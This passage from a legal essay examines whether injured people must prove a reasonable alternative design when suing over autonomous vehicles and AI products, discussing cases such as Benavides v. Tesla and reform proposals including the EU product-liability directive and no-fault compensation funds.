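Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, feared that plaintiffs would find alternatives too easily. Designers cannot make all of the almost infinite number of small improvements available to them before a crash, but afterward an expert needs to find only one that would have helped. Marchant and Lindor thought an expert could almost always find one, and that the manufacturer would then almost always lose because a small change seems inexpensive compared with a death. Marchant and Bazzi agree, and add that the alternative might be only a few lines of code.

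This responds directly to the claim that nobody can name a change, but "a few lines of code" describes a change to hand-written software. For a learned system, the expert might propose adding to the training data thousands of examples of buses that did not yield. That is also cheap, but nobody knows how it will affect the car's other decisions until somebody tests it. Marchant and Lindor concede in a footnote that the maker has a much stronger case if the flaw was hard to foresee or fix and came from a trade-off inherent in the safer, autonomous design.

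Jurors may not care about such trade-offs. In the 1990s General Motors defended pickup trucks whose side-mounted fuel tanks made fires more likely in side impacts. It argued that rear tanks were more dangerous in other collisions, and that its trucks were as safe overall as the alternatives. By Marchant and Bazzi's account, juries largely ignored this evidence. A Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court later set the verdict aside.

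Under section 2(b), the jurors should have listened, because an alternative design has to make the product safer overall. A maker might argue instead that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do, but Walker Smith expects courts to find that generally irrelevant. This argument compares the car with human drivers, when the issue is whether a better driverless car was possible.

The sceptics are therefore right that new crashes are legally relevant, even if juries give them little weight. Judges can enforce this requirement before or after a jury hears the case, as a court did in the Texas ladder case.

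### Settlements in Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, driving itself with a human operator on board, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi recount that the car's laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system, and the operator was watching a television show on her phone.

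A plaintiff could easily have proposed leaving the emergency braking on as the alternative design. Uber told federal investigators that it had switched the braking off to reduce erratic driving, so a court would have had to weigh the risk of unnecessary stops against the risk of failing to stop for pedestrians. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash, so no court considered the question.

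In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The natural alternative design was for the taxi to stay still after such a collision. Cruise made that change the following month in a recall of 950 vehicles, and reportedly settled with the woman in 2024. Under Rule 407 she could not have used the recall to prove a defect, but her expert could have proposed the same change.

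In both the Uber and Cruise cases, people outside the company could identify a better design without studying the network's weights. But a settlement is poor evidence of what a court would have held. General Motors, for example, settled with a motorcyclist who hit one of its self-driving test cars in 2017, although the police had blamed only him. Section 2(b) covers sellers and distributors, and neither Uber nor Cruise had sold the vehicle that caused the injury, so a court might have treated both cases as ordinary negligence.

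### A chatbot case at the pleading stage

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised similar questions about a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a character on the company's app, killed himself. Among other things, she complained that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed the product-liability claims in Garcia v. Character Technologies to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the Character.AI app rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. A plaintiff can describe an age check as an alternative design without knowing anything about the language model's weights. But a judge assumes the allegations are true at the pleading stage, so Garcia did not yet have to prove that any alternative was practicable or would have saved her son. The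 parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*

*Benavides*, which went to a jury, concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise at all times. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

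Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists three design defects that the plaintiffs' experts alleged:

- Autopilot shut off if a driver's hands were away from the wheel too long, but he could restart it at once by shifting into park and back into drive.
- Tesla had designed it for divided highways with limited access, yet drivers could switch it on wherever there were lane markings.
- It detected obstacles, including a pedestrian, but neither warned McGee nor braked.

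Each complaint implies an alternative, such as a longer lockout or a restriction to suitable roads. Only the third concerns the car's own reactions. Even there, the plaintiffs said the system had detected the obstacles, so they could focus their criticism on what should trigger a warning or emergency braking.

In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, according to Stempel's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025). McGee, the driver, admitted that he had not been driving safely but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Bloom dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim and let the failure-to-warn claim continue. Marquette Law School's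 *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* noted that Autopilot had by then been implicated in more than a dozen American deaths without a significant finding of liability in court. Many similar cases had been dismissed or settled, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla had refused to settle this one for $60 million.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School (2025) put Tesla's share at more than $42 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued afterwards that the plaintiffs lacked reliable expert evidence and that their design theories failed as a matter of law. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported in July that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama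 and Georgia had asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

The plaintiffs won without having to satisfy section 2(b), which Florida does not follow. The state's standard jury instructions define a defective design by consumer expectations, by weighing risks against benefits, or by both, and neither definition requires an alternative design.

Still, the case shows that plaintiffs can give a jury specific criticisms of an automated system without explaining how its network works. It is less useful for driverless cars, which have no driver to monitor. A harder case would be a serious injury caused by an error like the Google car's, where the sensors worked and the road was suitable but the prediction was wrong. The plaintiff would then probably have to propose a retrained network and defend it with replays.

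Under any of these replies, people with smaller claims would still have to pay for experts. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) describes a driver who blamed her crash on her car's touchscreen. She named no expert and offered no evidence that a safer design was feasible, and the judge ruled for Tesla without a trial. Her claim needed an expert even though it did not involve a learned driving system. In *Djemil v. Tesla, Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, a claim about a Model X's collision-mitigation features also failed for lack of evidence.

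## What could replace or ease the requirement for AI?

Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and breaks the leg of a pedestrian crossing with the signal. Under section 2(b), she must propose a better design and may need an expert with a simulator to defend it. Reformers have suggested several ways to spare her that expense. A court could infer a defect from the crash, judge the car's driving instead of its design, or require the manufacturer to prove there was no defect. She could also receive compensation under a system that doesn't consider whether the car was defective.

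### Inferring the defect from the crash

Courts could start with the malfunction inference, which needs no legislation. Marchant and Bazzi argue that a traffic violation may be enough to show a defect. An injured pedestrian would have to prove that the car ran a red light, that the driverless system was in control, and that no outside cause, such as a botched repair, fully explains the crash. She would not have to explain what went wrong inside the neural network.

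Twerski and Henderson accept strict liability for products that fail to perform their "manifestly intended function". They regard such failures as equivalent to manufacturing defects. Stopping at red lights is plainly part of a driverless car's intended function.

A bottler is liable for the rare cracked bottle even after taking all possible care. A manufacturer would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that every learned driving system makes some mistakes and that missing one red light in millions is an unavoidable risk. It would have a better defence if the car had a reason to cross, perhaps because a police officer waved it on or an ambulance needed the lane. The court would then have to judge a trade-off, which would mean comparing designs again. But the manufacturer holds the recordings, so it can easily raise such an explanation if one exists.

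If the car broke no traffic rule, the inference of a defect is much weaker. Google's car and its test driver both misjudged the bus in 2016, and people often have similar accidents in cars that work perfectly, so a court could infer little from such a collision. A few malfunctions are still obvious even if they break no traffic rule, such as when a car brakes hard on an empty road for no reason.

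Marchant and Bazzi also warn of the opposite problem, that manufacturers would pay for accidents other people caused if courts inferred a defect just because the car failed to anticipate a crash. Driverless cars can avoid many collisions that a human driver could not, so a lawyer can argue after almost any crash that the car should have anticipated it.

The consumer-expectations test leads to much the same result. Jurors know what a car should do at a red light, so the pedestrian has a good argument even in California, where *Soule* limits the test to failures that people can judge from everyday experience. Abraham and Rabin go further in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018), arguing that once software causes nearly all the injuries from these cars, it will no longer be rational to exclude the test on the ground that the product is complex.

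Twerski and Henderson think that a test of this kind, applied to a product that worked as intended, amounts to "the jury's whim", because jurors would rely on their own experience rather than the evidence. This objection is weak at a red light, where jurors' experience is sound, but strong in the bus case, because few jurors have any idea how often a good driving system should misjudge a bus.

### Judging how the car drives

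In 2017 the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed assessing the safety of the whole fleet. All the cars running one operating system drive the same way, so in effect they have a single driver, and data from the fleet show how well it drives. Under Geistfeld's test, the manufacturer meets its duty to design the system safely if testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It must also warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it can do by disclosing what a year's insurance for the car should cost. Two federal regulations would make these requirements uniform nationwide.

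The pedestrian's case would then turn on why the car missed the light. The test protects only a fully functioning system, so the manufacturer would still be strictly liable if a camera had failed or if the cause was a programming error. But suppose the network simply misread the signal. In hand-written software, an error is code that does not do what the programmer intended. Nobody wrote the network's weights with a particular intention, so the parties would argue over whether the misreading was an error or part of the risk that remains in a safe fleet. If it was the latter, she loses. (Geistfeld would let her sue for ordinary negligence if the manufacturer had protected its customers at the expense of bystanders.)

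Proving the threshold before sale would also take a great deal of driving. If deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is

*e*^(−*rm*).

If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving without a death falls to 5% after about 3/*r* miles. Americans suffer roughly 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which gives RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death to show that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. To show that the fleet is twice as safe, the manufacturer must rule out any death rate above half the human one, which takes 550 million miles without a death. The manufacturer could count injuries instead, since they are far more common, but a system that is good at avoiding minor collisions may not be as good at avoiding fatal ones.

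Geistfeld's test would make a good overall safety record decisive. The General Motors pickup cases, in which juries gave little weight to the trucks' overall safety, point to a more basic objection to this. A good overall record does not justify a dangerous fuel tank if the manufacturer could have moved the tank and made the truck safer still. Evidence that moving the tanks would cause other fires, however, is directly relevant under section 2(b), because it concerns the effects of the proposed change.

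In the earlier example, the $300 sensor would have cut the expected crashes from 10 to three and saved more than it cost. Suppose human drivers would have had 25 crashes over the same distance. With 10 crashes, the fleet is more than twice as safe as they are, so the manufacturer passes Geistfeld's test without fitting the sensor. But under section 2(b), a victim whom the sensor would have saved still has a plausible claim.

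The best reply is that legal uncertainty could keep the cars off the road. In this example, having no driverless cars would mean 15 extra crashes, compared with seven from leaving out the sensor. If fear of lawsuits would lead manufacturers to withhold the cars, giving up the sensor is worthwhile. Abraham and Rabin doubt that manufacturers would do so, because the profits from driverless cars will be so large.

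A court could instead ask whether a competent human driver would have avoided the crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard for approving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The pedestrian would win easily without engineering evidence, since a competent driver stops at a red light.

But comparing the car with a human driver sets too low a standard when the machine can do better. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably also have killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, although the Uber car's laser sensors reportedly detected her in time to stop. A court that compared the car only with a human driver might have found Uber not liable. Courts could avoid this by treating the human driver as a minimum. A car that drove worse than a competent person would be defective, and if it drove at least as well, a victim could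 still try to prove a better design.

Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University proposes a new category of "risk management defects" for AI products. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), these products are hard to assess because they exhibit "behavior", while product law deals with fixed conditions. Courts can hold people and companies to standards of behaviour, but not products.

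On a natural reading, the pedestrian would have to show that the manufacturer managed the risk of missed red lights badly. She might point to too little testing at junctions, or to earlier near misses that nobody investigated. This looks much like negligence. Her lawyers would need the company's internal records, but they could read a test log much more easily than a model's weights.

Duffourc also notes that courts disagree about which software counts as a product, and that the same online gambling application was a product in one state but not in another. A car is plainly a product, so the pedestrian does not face this problem, but someone harmed by a chatbot may.

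### Making the manufacturer disprove the defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does not require a claimant to offer an alternative design, although she must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers software as well as physical goods and, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

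Several presumptions make that easier. Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it;
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, much like the one that injured the waitress in *Escola*. A driverless car that runs a red light may well count too. The pedestrian could also rely on a breach of safety law if the vehicle rules require automated cars to obey traffic signals.

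Article 10 also provides a presumption for cases where technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove. If the claimant shows that it is likely, the court presumes it, and the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. According to the preamble, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

This is the provision that would matter in the bus case, where the car broke no rule. How much it helps depends on the ordinary standard of proof. German judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that a defect is likely makes a claimant's task easier. In countries where claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not, the provision may add little.

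Even if manufacturers cannot explain the network either, they can rebut the presumption by replaying the crash to show that the car responded well, or that nothing it could have done would have prevented the injury. The directive also keeps a defence for defects that no one could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict it.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the claimant can also request access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. Mondaq calls this the directive's most significant innovation, but American plaintiffs already have discovery, which is generally broader. An American court that wanted to go as far as Europe on the burden of proof could follow *Barker*, which requires the manufacturer to justify its design once the plaintiff shows that the design injured her. *Barker*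 is more generous in one respect, since the plaintiff does not first have to show that proof would be excessively difficult.

The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposes similar ideas in *Product liability*. The law there already formally imposes strict liability, but the commission reports that claimants may face significant hurdles in proving defect and causation in complex technical cases. It proposes to include software and AI systems in the definition of a product. In cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", it would add a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism.

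People injured by learned driving systems could often use the presumption if "exceptional" means severe, but if it means rare, they may lose access to it as such systems become common. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year, so Parliament is unlikely to act before 2028. Northern Ireland will follow the European rules instead, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

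### Paying without proof of a defect

Abraham and Rabin would drop the requirement to prove a defect. Their plan, which they call Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, is modelled on workers' compensation, the system that replaced most lawsuits over injuries at work. Manufacturers would pay into a national fund, which would compensate anyone who suffered a bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle. Each manufacturer would pay according to its market share at first, then according to how often and how badly its vehicles injured people once there were enough data.

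In their Bloomberg Law article they suggest these benefits:

- medical expenses without limit;
- up to $1 million for lost wages, adjusted for inflation;
- up to $500,000, on a fixed scale, for the non-financial losses of a permanent or long-term injury;
- up to $1 million for the heirs of someone who dies.

The pedestrian would get the car owner's insurance details and file a claim with the insurer, which would handle the paperwork for a commission. If her treatment cost $60,000 and she lost $20,000 in wages, she would recover the whole $80,000 without hiring an expert. Someone with a claim of that size could hardly afford to litigate a design defect.

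In return, she could not sue the manufacturer over a defect. The fund would not pay for damaged property or for injuries that owners cause by their own negligence, such as failing to install a software update. In rare cases, it would also deny payment to a pedestrian who was largely to blame for the accident. Abraham and Rabin leave the details open for people injured in conventional cars, but they would prefer access to the fund or compulsory no-fault insurance over a lawsuit.

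The plan would start only when highly automated vehicles made up 25% of all registered vehicles, or about 70 million of the roughly 280 million in the United States. Abraham and Rabin say the figure is "not set in stone", but under any similar threshold, people injured by today's driverless taxis would still have to bring ordinary claims.

Twerski and Henderson reject liability based on causation alone. Without a defect requirement, they write, "everything ends up being a cause in fact of everything else." If a cyclist swerves around a stationary driverless car and hits a bus, the car, the bus and the cyclist are all causes of the injury. They also think nobody could insure against such losses, because people sure of compensation would use products carelessly.

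The second point is weak here. A passenger in a driverless car has few opportunities to be careless, and pedestrians have good reason to avoid being hit even if their hospital bills are covered. The cyclist's case is harder, and lawyers would argue over whether the car's operation caused the injury. Abraham and Rabin simplify one version of the problem by letting a bystander injured by two automated cars choose which to claim against.

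Great Britain already has a similar law. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated car must pay people injured in an accident that the car causes while driving itself, and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer, rather than the injured person, may then have to prove a defect, but it can afford the experts.

Abraham and Rabin's plan could also give manufacturers too little incentive to improve safety. They expect manufacturers to compare the cost of a safety feature with the payments it would save. In the sensor example, a manufacturer that bore the full $5 million cost of each crash would add the sensor, spending $30 million to save $35 million. But the plan limits benefits. If the fund paid an average of $2 million per crash, preventing seven crashes would save the manufacturer only $14 million, and it would leave the sensor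 out. Higher benefits would solve this, and Abraham and Rabin describe their figures as a working assumption.

Other advocates of strict liability would rely on the courts. Georgia Tech's Desai suggested in *‘Strict liability’* in November 2026 that AI companies could be liable for harm if judges treated the technology as abnormally dangerous, like explosives. That would shift the risk from the public to the companies. The pedestrian would then need to prove only that the car had caused her injury and that the danger was the kind that justified the strict rule.

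An injured plaintiff would probably have trouble persuading a judge to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. American courts usually reserve this doctrine for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, such as blasting. Driving is common, and a driverless car that crashes less often than a human driver fits the doctrine poorly. The argument may be stronger for AI systems that could cause much larger disasters.

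### Bills and principles in the United States

The AI LEAD Act, the main federal proposal, would create a national product-liability law for AI systems but keep the alternative-design requirement. Under the text on Congress.wiki, a person suing over a defective design would have to prove a reasonable alternative design, a requirement worded almost the same as section 2(b).

The bill also includes two of the Restatement's exceptions. A claimant does not need to show an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", though Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define the phrase. A court may also infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, which is the pedestrian's best option.

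The bill may offer another way around the requirement. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, it would separately make developers liable for selling a product that was "defective and unreasonably dangerous", the language of section 402A. The alternative-design clause applies only to design claims under another part of the bill. A plaintiff could argue that the separate claim requires no alternative design, and a developer would reply that this reading makes the clause pointless.

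Courts may never have to decide how to apply the AI LEAD Act, because it may not become law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) records that the bill reached the Senate on 29 September 2025 and went to the Judiciary Committee. In August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed its status as introduced. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The American Law Institute, which wrote section 2(b), began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, with Geistfeld as its reporter. The project is to produce principles, which recommend what the law should be, rather than a new Restatement. Section 2(b) will therefore remain the rule in the states that follow it unless their own courts or legislatures change it. Geistfeld's 2017 proposal kept ordinary design claims for a manufacturer's failure to make the vehicle's deployment reasonably safe, which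 could include letting it drive on unsuitable roads.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures should mostly leave the subject alone. Dickinson says general common-law principles can already deal with AI, while laws written for a particular technology soon go out of date and tend to favour the large companies that help shape them. This supports letting judges decide, but it doesn't settle which rule they should choose, because the malfunction inference, *Barker*'s shifted burden and section 2(b) are all part of the common law already.
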